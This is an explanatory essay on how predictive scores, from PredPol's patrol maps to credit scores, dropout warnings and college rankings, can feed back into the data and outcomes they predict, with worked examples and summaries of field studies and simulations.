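Randomizing decisions in a criminal court can harm people who had no say in it. Releasing high-risk defendants at random could expose others to violence, and jailing low-risk defendants at random would take away their freedom to get better data. Comparing strict and lenient judges requires neither, because it uses decisions the court has already made.

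## Tracing the feedback loop in predictive policing

A police force gets less data on the streets it doesn't patrol, much as a lender gets no new data on the applicants it refuses. If a forecast decides where officers go, and what they find there feeds the next forecast, the same streets could keep getting the most patrols whatever happens elsewhere. Critics have made this charge most often against PredPol, a program that grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles. Almost sixty American cities used it by 2015, according to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023). The strength of the loop depends largely on how crimes get into the data.

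### How PredPol scores a street

PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and scores every box for every shift. Officers receive a map of the highest-scoring boxes and patrol them when they aren't answering calls. The score uses the type, place and time of past crimes, and no information about individual people.

The method comes from earthquake research. Burglars often return to areas where they have succeeded, so one burglary raises the risk of another nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for one area, which amounts to:

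expected crimes per day = μ + the sum of θωe^(−ωt) over all past crimes in the area

Here μ is the area's background rate, *t* is the number of days since each past crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. The day after a single crime, the expected rate is 0.028, almost three times the background. After ten days it is 0.017, and after thirty it is 0.011.

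The formula treats all recorded incidents alike, but incidents reach the records in two ways. Residents report some of them, regardless of where the police are patrolling. Officers discover others on patrol, such as drug possession. A discovered incident raises the box's score, which makes officers more likely to return and discover something else. A reported burglary raises the score just as much, but it would usually have entered the records without a patrol.

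### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records alone could not show whether its forecasts were right, so the researchers needed another estimate of where drug crime happens. They estimated how many people in each part of the city used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of invented residents whose demographics match the real population's.

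Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly poor and non-White residents, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

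That result shows bias in the starting data, not a feedback loop, because the records stayed the same regardless of where the algorithm would have sent officers. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted location and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other locations then grew wider than in the run without the extra crimes.

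The 20% was an assumption, and Oakland's police were not patrolling by these forecasts. The estimates of drug crime also assume that people commit it near where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends this assumption on the grounds that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. The simulated loop depends on officers finding more crime where the algorithm sends them, but not on this assumption about where people commit drug crime.

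### Why a small difference can grow

Ensign and colleagues model the loop with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area that matches its colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

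If crime is equally common in both areas, the split should settle at 50:50, but it settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of patrols. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black balls because officers used to favour area A, A's long-run share will average 60% and probably lie between 50% and 69%. Further patrols don't correct the old imbalance, because the officer discovers crimes in proportion to the number of visits.

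Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If *b* is B's share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is:

0.11*b* / (0.11*b* + 0.10(1 − *b*))

When *b* is 50%, this chance is 52.4%, which is also B's correct share of patrols. But the chance keeps rising with *b*, and is 90.8% when *b* is 90%. It is always higher than *b* until *b* reaches 100%, so in the long run every patrol goes to B.

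However, B's share can grow very slowly. If each area starts with 100 balls and we ignore chance, B would have only about 59% of the balls when the urn held 10,000. Its share would not reach 90% until the urn held more than three trillion.

The process speeds up if old records drop out, as they do in PredPol, because each new ball then makes up a larger share of the balls in the urn. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates for two parts of Oakland, 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier area, although its correct share of patrols was 56.7%.

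#### When residents report crimes too

Reported incidents act as a brake, because they arrive from both areas every day. Suppose residents report incidents at the same rates, 3.69 and 2.82 a day, and the urn gives equal weight to reported and discovered incidents. If *x* is the busier area's share of patrols, the average number of balls added each day is:

busier area: 0.5 × 3.69*x* + 0.5 × 3.69

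quieter area: 0.5 × 2.82(1 − *x*) + 0.5 × 2.82

The split stops changing when the busier area's share of the new balls equals *x*. That condition simplifies to:

0.435*x*² + 2.82*x* − 1.845 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is 59.9%. The busier area therefore gets about three percentage points more of the patrols than it should. Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how much the mixture matters:

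| Weight on discovered incidents | Busier area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 6% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

Reported incidents reduce the error without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise, but in this example the error is small unless discovered incidents dominate the data. Anyone judging a forecasting system should therefore ask what share of its incidents officers discovered themselves. The calculation assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate, which they may not.

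### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often officers patrol an area. Suppose that in 1,000 days an officer makes 900 visits to area A and finds a crime on 10% of them, and makes 100 visits to area B and finds a crime on 11%. The records show 90 incidents in A and 11 in B, so A appears to have about eight times as much crime. The force then discards 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, which leaves 9 in A and 9.9 in B, the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

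This method throws away about 82 of the 101 records. A police force could keep them all by dividing each area's count by its share of visits, which gives 100 for A and 110 for B. Both methods change only the data that go into the program, so a force can use either without seeing a vendor's formula.

Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol's algorithm, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without it, the predicted split between two areas varied wildly from run to run, but with it the predictions fluctuated around the correct split.

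The correction requires records that some police forces don't keep. A force must know where its officers went. It must also know which incidents they discovered themselves, because discarding reported incidents in the same way would create a new error. The jurisdiction Jabri studied, for example, did not record where its patrol cars went.

The correction also assumes that a visit reveals crime equally well everywhere. If officers search twice as many people per visit in area A as in area B, A will still look twice as criminal after the correction. The correction also can't recover any information about an area that officers never visit. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if discovered and reported incidents don't track true crime rates.

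### Crimes that victims report

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that PredPol's main reply to its critics was that it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. This is a strong answer to the Oakland study's version of the loop. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses made about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene made about 6%. If discovered incidents had a weight of 6% in the urn, the busier area would get 56.9% of patrols, almost exactly the correct share.

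A field experiment in Pittsburgh offers similar evidence. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) deliberately used offences whose recording depends less on police being present. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers made only four arrests during the experiment's 20,000 hot spot patrols. So few arrests can't add much to the next forecast, though officers may also record other incidents.

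Victims report a larger share of crimes in some districts than in others. Suppose one district has 1,000 robberies a year and victims report 10% of them, while another has 600 and victims report 25%. The police will have 100 robberies on record in the first district and 150 in the second, so a forecast based on those records will predict more robberies in the second district, even though it has fewer.

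Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia, where a survey of about 10,000 residents asks whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The researchers simulated crimes across the city and removed the ones that victims would not have reported. A model like PredPol's then shifted its predicted hot spots from high-crime districts with low reporting to districts where more victims report. A simple moving average of past crimes also predicted too few hot spots where reporting was low.

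Because the simulated patrols never changed the data, this is a lasting bias rather than a feedback loop, and correcting for patrol frequency would not remove it. More generally, HRDAG points out that differences in community reporting can distort a forecast, just as differences in police attention can.

The direction of the distortion is hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing. Where that holds, forecasts would send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods than their share of assaults justifies. By contrast, the 2024 paper on under-reporting describes research in Kensington that found racially mixed communities less willing to report crime.

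A police force can look for such differences before it builds a forecast. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and investigating those that stand out. The force can't work out from an unusual profile how much crime is missing from its records, but it can use the profile to decide where a victim survey would be most useful.

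### Older methods in Baltimore

A police force that stops using PredPol may go back to hot spot maps, which show where recent crimes cluster. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two such maps, one based on the past month of crime and one on a longer history. The study simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. The simulation's eight versions varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents also reported 40% of crimes.

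Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes there. The detected crimes then helped determine where officers went next.

All three methods showed signs of a loop. PredPol had the highest average detection rate in seven of the eight versions. In six versions, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime. But under PredPol, patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight versions, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer one. PredPol might therefore lose its advantage if a city used it for several years.

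Whether patrols drifted towards Black or White neighbourhoods depended on which crimes PredPol used. They shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when it used all crimes, with areas such as Canton and Mount Vernon getting a larger share of patrols than their share of crime. A city therefore can't assume that Oakland's result applies to its own data.

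The simulation is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how strong the loop would be in Baltimore. It assumes that police records contain all crime, that residents of every neighbourhood report at the same rate and that patrols deter nobody. The 50% detection rate also seems far too high for crimes such as burglary, which officers rarely witness.

### Evidence from real patrols

Apart from the Pittsburgh experiment, all the evidence so far comes from mathematics or simulation. These studies show that a feedback loop can occur and what would make it worse, but not whether one occurred in a city that used PredPol. Several studies of real forecasts and patrols bear on that question.

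#### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes chosen by either a predictive algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days. Total arrests in each division did not rise on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

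The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with PredPol's did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests. It doesn't show that either kind of map was fair, because the analysts may have sent officers to the same neighbourhoods. Its data also excluded stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and Brantingham and colleagues note that only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public are arrests.

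The trial also could not detect a loop that builds up over months. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions and added to the same crime records, so any distortion from one kind of day could affect the maps on both. The algorithm also used burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or offences that leave officers more discretion.

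#### Where PredPol sent officers

The American news websites The Markup and Gizmodo obtained millions of PredPol's real predictions from an unsecured server. Their 2021 investigation covered 38 American cities and counties. In 20 of them, most White residents lived in areas that PredPol targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four places and of most Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, the most-targeted areas had a disproportionate number of low-income households.

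These figures show who would have seen more patrols if officers had followed the maps. They don't show whether the maps were wrong, because crime may have been more common in those areas. They don't show a feedback loop either, and in the 11 places that supplied arrest data, the arrest rate in predicted areas was about the same on days with and without a PredPol prediction.

A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders had found a similar pattern, according to The Markup. It estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity with some loss of accuracy. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive said the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Extra patrols can be a burden or a protection, depending partly on what officers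 do when they arrive, which the score doesn't measure.

#### Accuracy in Plainfield

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

Part of the reason is the low base rate. The program made about 80 predictions a day in Plainfield, where no more than 22 crimes were reported on any day. The article gives no success rate for boxes chosen at random, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts beat chance.

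Jabri's data from another jurisdiction allow a rough comparison. Boxes on PredPol's list had about 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 shifts, compared with 1.7 across all shifts for boxes listed at least once in three years. PredPol therefore did much better than chance there, although more than 99% of the time, no serious crime would still have occurred in a box during a shift for which it was listed.

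Plainfield's police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols, and their data showed that officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations. A forecast that officers ignore wastes money but can't create a feedback loop.

#### A natural experiment

Jabri comes closest to measuring the loop in practice. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where officers were told to patrol PredPol's boxes between calls. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to generate its day-shift map. Officers then saw only the new map, but the program kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes in the background. This let Jabri compare the boxes officers had received before the change with similar boxes calculated afterward that they never saw.

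| Type of incident | Average in PredPol boxes, per 1,000 shifts | Estimated change when officers received the box | Did it feed the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls about gunfire | 0.5 | Up by 0.5 to 0.6 | Yes |
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | Down by about 3 | Yes, for most types |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | Up by 0.8 (weak evidence) | No |

The rise in calls about gunfire is field evidence for one part of the feedback loop that critics describe. Sending officers to a box increased an input that would make the program select that box again. Residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, or officers may hear shots themselves.

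The fall in serious crime was about five times as large as the rise in gunfire calls, so if the program counted each incident equally, patrolling a box would usually have lowered its later scores. Patrols appear to have deterred more crime than they added to the records, at least for the crimes this jurisdiction chose to forecast. A force that added traffic offences to its forecast might get the opposite result.

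The estimates are imprecise. The fall in serious crime could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about six crimes per 1,000 shifts. Jabri also had no direct record of where officers went and did not track how the forecasts changed in response.

Concerns about race would have remained even if the feedback loop had been weaker. Arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell in the patrolled boxes, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionately. There was also some evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose.

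None of these field studies traced a whole loop from a forecast to a patrol, then to new records and a changed forecast. A police force could test for a loop by randomly leaving some high-scoring boxes off its maps for several months. If there were a loop, the scores of the boxes on the maps would rise relative to those left off. The force should run the test separately for each type of crime, because a fall in burglary could hide a rise in discovered offences.

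### After PredPol

Predictive policing has continued despite public concern about PredPol. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. According to The Markup, SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter) hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-management platform called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought PredPol's prediction code, but it already owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting product.

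Newer systems can also depend more on what officers discover. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a 2026 404 Media investigation, which found that the US Border Patrol analyses Americans' financial activity and other data and passes the results to local police. Officers then pull over drivers whom they don't suspect of any specific crime. If the results of those stops feed later predictions, the system will have few reports from victims to limit the feedback loop.

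British police use predictive models for both people and places. Avon and Somerset's models score individuals, and West Midlands Police has a model that predicts knife crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists the West Midlands model as an example of hot spot mapping and warns that arrests from stop and search can send officers back to the same places. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map covering England and Wales by 2030. Its designers could reduce the risk of a loop by separating records of knives found in searches from records of stabbings and robberies that victims report.

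The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone concerns individuals, so it doesn't generally cover maps of risky places. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning while in use to reduce feedback loops as far as possible. But the Act's list of high-risk police uses mainly covers tools that assess people or evidence, so that duty probably wouldn't apply to a program that scores only 500-foot boxes either.

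## Testing whether a score brings about what it predicts

When officers patrolled the areas PredPol flagged in the jurisdiction Jabri studied, calls about gunfire rose and serious crime fell. The rise in calls may have been only a change in the records, but the fall in crime probably reflected a change in behavior. Scoring people can also change either their records or their behavior. A refused loan can leave a borrower with a thin credit file without making her any less reliable, or it can push her into debts she can't repay. A lender can correct a distorted record by collecting better data, but if its own decisions cause defaults, better data will measure those defaults more precisely without preventing them.

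### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by what the decision changes:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | A college admits few applicants from one group, so fewer people from that group apply the next year |
| Individual | The target trait | Police patrol a street more often, so people commit fewer crimes there |
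| Feature | The inputs | A borrower opens several credit lines to improve her score, without becoming better able to repay |
| Outcome | The recorded outcome | A lender charges a borrower more interest because she seems risky, which makes her more likely to default |
| Model | The data used for retraining | An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them |

Individual and outcome loops change what people do or what happens to them, while the other three kinds change the data. Missing outcomes produce a model loop, and so did patrols in the urn model of policing, because they determined which crimes entered the records.

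A sampling loop is easy to mistake for a change in people. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers with a 5% risk of default and 100 with a 25% risk, for an overall default rate of 15%. It raises its interest rate, and half of the low-risk borrowers go elsewhere. The default rate rises to about 18%, although no borrower has become riskier. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lender whose rates put off low-risk borrowers most. If such a lender responded to the extra defaults by raising its rate again, it could lose more of its low-risk borrowers.

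Individual and feature loops are also hard to tell apart. If a college publishes its admission rule, some pupils will learn more mathematics and others will learn only how to take the test, but both groups' scores will rise. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that many papers blur this distinction and point out that lending can involve all five loops at once.

Some feedback loops correct errors. In one simulation, a content recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, but feedback from users' clicks gradually removed the error.

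### A credit score that doubles the risk

Suppose a lender charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk, and the larger payments make them more likely to default. For one type of borrower, the relationship is:

actual risk = 10% + half of the predicted risk

The lender's first data come from borrowers who all paid its lowest rate, the one it would charge someone with a predicted risk of zero. Of these, 10% defaulted, so its first model predicts 10%. The lender then sets interest rates by the model and retrains it each year on the new results:

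| Model | Predicted risk | Defaults that follow |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 15% |
| Second | 15% | 17.5% |
| Third | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| After many rounds | 20% | 20% |

The final score is perfectly calibrated, but its use has doubled these borrowers' risk of default, from 10% at the lowest interest rate to 20% at the rate they now pay. The lender can't discover this from its recent records, because every borrower of this type has paid the higher rate. The records would look the same if these borrowers had a 20% risk whatever interest rate they paid.

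#### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) open *Performative Prediction* with a similar loan example. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model is stable if retraining it on the data produced by its own use gives the same model. In the example, the 20% prediction is stable.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly predictions affect outcomes. In the example, raising the prediction by 1 point raises defaults by half a point, so each round of retraining halves the gap between the prediction and 20%. If a 1-point rise in the prediction raised defaults by 1.2 points, the predictions would rise over five rounds from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%.

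Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Retraining settles on a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how steeply the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training is meant to minimise, rises as the model moves away from its best setting. β measures how much a small change in the data or the model can alter the direction in which training adjusts the model. For a single prediction with a squared-error loss, as in the example, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. In the example, ε is 0.5.

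Some systems have no stable model. For example, a school might tutor every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%. Suppose some pupils will graduate if they get tutoring and drop out if they don't. When the model predicts a 100% risk for these pupils, they get tutoring and graduate. The school retrains the model, which now predicts 0% for similar pupils. The next group gets no tutoring and drops out, and after retraining the prediction returns to 100%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

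#### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which makes the smallest errors on the data that its own use produces. Suppose the lender measures error by squaring the difference between its prediction and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable prediction of 20%, the average squared error is 0.16. If the lender predicted zero risk and charged its lowest rate, 10% would default and the average would be 0.10.

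The zero prediction is therefore too low but has a smaller average error, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. If the lender retrained its model, it would raise the prediction after one round, because the data would show 10% of borrowers defaulting.

An optimal model can also be bad for borrowers. If a predicted default risk of 100% led a lender to charge an interest rate so high that everyone defaulted, the prediction would have no error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable measures of error, stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little effect on outcomes. But both definitions are based only on prediction error, and a lender also needs to know how many people would default under each model.

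Missing outcomes make the problem harder. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender whose applicants try harder to repay if its model gives credit scores more weight. Retraining only on accepted applicants was one of the worst methods tested.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Checking a score's accuracy after an organisation starts using it can't show whether the score helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that decides to give radiotherapy only to the dying cancer patients with the best predicted survival, to spare the others its side effects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these patients benefited most from radiotherapy, because fast-growing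 tumours respond better to it.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and used to treat them all. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second were alive. Without treatment, only 20 of the second group would survive that long.

When a school uses a dropout score to choose pupils for tutoring, the score can help prevent the dropouts it predicts. Suppose 10 of 100 low-risk pupils and 40 of 100 high-risk pupils used to drop out, and tutoring cuts the high-risk figure to 15. The table includes each score's C statistic, which measures how well the score ranks people, with ties counted as half.

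| | Before anyone used the score | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer patients alive after six months, out of 200 | 100 | 80 |
| C statistic of the survival score | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Pupils who drop out, out of 200 | 50 | 25 |
| C statistic of the dropout score | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the hospital's score appears to have improved, although 20 more patients have died, and the school's score appears to have failed, although it has helped to halve the number of dropouts. A manager who looked only at accuracy would keep the hospital's score and scrap the school's. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also uses dropout warnings as a case where the institution wants its predictions to change the outcome.

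Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. In the lender's case, the first model predicted that 10% would default, and 15% did. That error was the only sign in the records that the interest rate affected defaults, and retraining removed it.

Their proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups. Their simulations suggest that the problem can arise without unusually large treatment effects. They criticise guidance from American and European medicines regulators for focusing on how well a model predicts once it is in use, because this would not reveal the hospital's mistake.

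### What happens when old defaults disappear

Credit records offer a way to test whether a score helps cause what it predicts, because most countries delete old defaults after a fixed time. If a bad record makes it harder to find work or borrow cheaply, it could help cause the next default, and finding work and borrowing should get easier once the old default is deleted.

*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) studies a change in how long Swedish credit registries kept records of defaults. Anyone with a recent default has a flag on their credit report. Employers can see the flag, but not the credit score or the number of defaults. Until October 2003, the registries kept each default for three years and then until the end of that calendar year. After the change, they deleted it exactly three years after recording it. Someone who defaulted in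 February 2001 therefore had the flag for three years, while someone who defaulted in February 2000 had it for about eight months longer. The change made little difference for people who defaulted late in the year.

The economists used this pattern to separate the effect of the flag from other differences. They compared people who defaulted in 2000 with people who defaulted in 2001, and checked whether the gap between the two groups was larger for those who defaulted early in the year than for those who defaulted late. Their sample was 15,232 people who had borrowed from pawnbrokers. In an average year before the deletion, 43% of them worked the whole year.

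Losing the flag about five and a half months sooner raised this employment rate by 2.8 percentage points in the year of the deletion, and raised annual wages by about $480. In the version published in 2018, Bos and colleagues estimate that an extra year with the flag reduces employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000, which is a smaller employment effect per month.

Two findings suggest that employers were rejecting people because of the flag. If employment had risen mainly because borrowing became easier, for example to pay for travel to work, people's spouses might have earned more too, but their incomes did not detectably change. Borrowing increased only among people with many deleted defaults, while employment rose about as much among people with few. Employers couldn't tell these groups apart, so they probably rejected some people with a single default because others with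 the flag had many.

This is good evidence that a default reduces someone's income, which is one part of a self-fulfilling loop. The loop is complete only if the lost income then causes new defaults.

#### Smaller effects in the United States

American credit bureaus remove the flag for Chapter 13 bankruptcy after seven years and for Chapter 7, the other main type, after ten. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) compared the two groups of filers around the seventh year, using credit records for about 300,000 people and earnings records for 3.5 million.

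| Outcome | Average before removal | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594 | Up 9 points immediately |
| Credit card limits | $2,784 | Up $1,328 after three years |
| Share with a mortgage | 41% | Up 2 points after one year |
| Employment | | Up 0.2 points after three years |

The study ruled out an employment effect larger than 0.4 points. *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Employment, Earnings and Entrepreneurship* (Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole) found that more people moved into self-employment or regular jobs after losing the flag. Dobbie and colleagues also looked at moves into and out of work, but their results varied widely with the method.

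They suggest that the effect was larger in Sweden because default is much rarer there, so a flag makes a worse impression. Fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage in 2008, while about 21% of American households were late on some debt in 2007. The American flags were also older, and the Swedish study covered people with an unusually weak position in the job market. The American results therefore don't show that a recent default is harmless to someone looking for work.

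Dobbie and colleagues also tested whether the flag had been informative. Among people with similar earlier credit scores, those whose flag had recently disappeared were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than people who had never filed for bankruptcy. The people whose flag had disappeared were about as likely as others to stay employed. These results give lenders a reason to consider old bankruptcies, but give employers little reason to do so.

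*What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) found that bankrupts' scores jumped when the flag disappeared, but that they later missed more payments than their scores with the flag had predicted. These extra missed payments also count against the idea that the flag itself caused most of the risk, since they happened after the flag had gone. One possible reason for them is that bankrupts could now borrow more. Dobbie and colleagues found no such long-term harm in their data, which covered three years after removal.

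Neither result rules out the loop in the lender's example, which works through the interest rate on a loan. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* reports that interest rates on new car loans fell when bankruptcy flags disappeared. To measure the loop, a researcher would have to test whether the lower rates also reduced defaults on loans of the same size.

### How rankings change colleges

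College rankings, which score institutions, show how a score can change several of its own inputs at once. *U.S. News & World Report*, which publishes the best-known American ranking, has long counted spending per student. Until 2018 it also counted the share of applicants a college accepted, and a lower share improved the college's rank.

Suppose a college has 10,000 applicants, admits 4,000 of them and enrols 1,000, and then rises in the ranking. The next year, 12,500 people apply, and 30% of those admitted enrol instead of 25%. The college now needs to admit only 3,333 people to fill the same 1,000 places, so its acceptance rate falls from 40% to 27%. Under the old formula, that would have improved its rank again, although its teaching was the same.

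Spending can rise for the same reason. If the college charges each student $2,000 more and spends the money on them, its spending per student rises by $2,000. O'Neil points out in *Weapons of Math Destruction* that the formula left out what students pay, so a college could gain from spending more without being penalized for charging more.

She also describes the loop in reverse. A college that falls in the ranking attracts fewer strong students and professors, and its alumni donate less, so it reports worse figures the next year. By then its lower rank may be accurate, partly because the ranking itself helped make the college worse.

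College rankings can produce several of Pagan and colleagues' loops at once. A better rank changes who applies, which is a sampling loop. If it also brings in money that pays for smaller classes, and students learn more as a result, that is an individual loop. If a college encourages students with no chance of admission to apply so that it can reject them, only the inputs to the ranking change.

Researchers can measure these effects when a magazine changes its ranking formula. If it drops an input or changes its weight, some colleges move up or down even though the colleges themselves have not changed. Researchers can then compare those colleges' applications and spending over the next few years with those of similar colleges whose rank stayed the same.

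### How to detect the loop

#### Treating similar people differently at random

The lender in the example could take borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% and charge a randomly chosen half of them its lowest rate. If 10% of that half defaulted and 20% of the others did, the interest rate must have caused the difference. Nobody would pay more than the lender would normally have charged.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for such effects by assigning predictions at random before anyone trains or uses a model. They give a formula for the number of people needed in each of the two groups:

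N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

Here *s* is the sum of the two groups' default rates and *d* is the difference between them. For rates of 10% and 20%, N is 98. For rates of 10% and 11%, it is about 7,200, so a small lender could easily miss a small effect.

The formula gives the minimum number of people needed. At that size, the expected difference only just reaches the usual 5% significance level, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Raising the chance of finding it to 80% requires roughly twice as many people. The method also assumes that a prediction affects everyone alike. If a "high risk" label discouraged some pupils and brought useful help to others, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

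Randomising who sees the score is often easier than randomising the predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to some doctors and not others, then compare how all their patients fare. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes such a trial in 73 schools, about half of which introduced a dropout warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent, but no measurable change in suspensions or low grades.

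#### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

When people who score above a cutoff are treated differently, those just above and just below it should otherwise be almost identical. A sudden difference in their later outcomes is then probably an effect of the treatment.

The Wisconsin study used this method on a state system that sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 70% of high-risk pupils, but that gap alone can't show whether the label helped, harmed or did nothing. Near the threshold, being placed in a higher risk category seemed to make pupils 5% more likely to graduate, with a 95% interval from −2% to 12%. The label may therefore have helped pupils near the threshold, had no effect or harmed them slightly, but a large self-fulfilling effect on them is unlikely.

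The weak result may reflect how little the schools did with the warnings. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave schools no fixed instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help pupils received.

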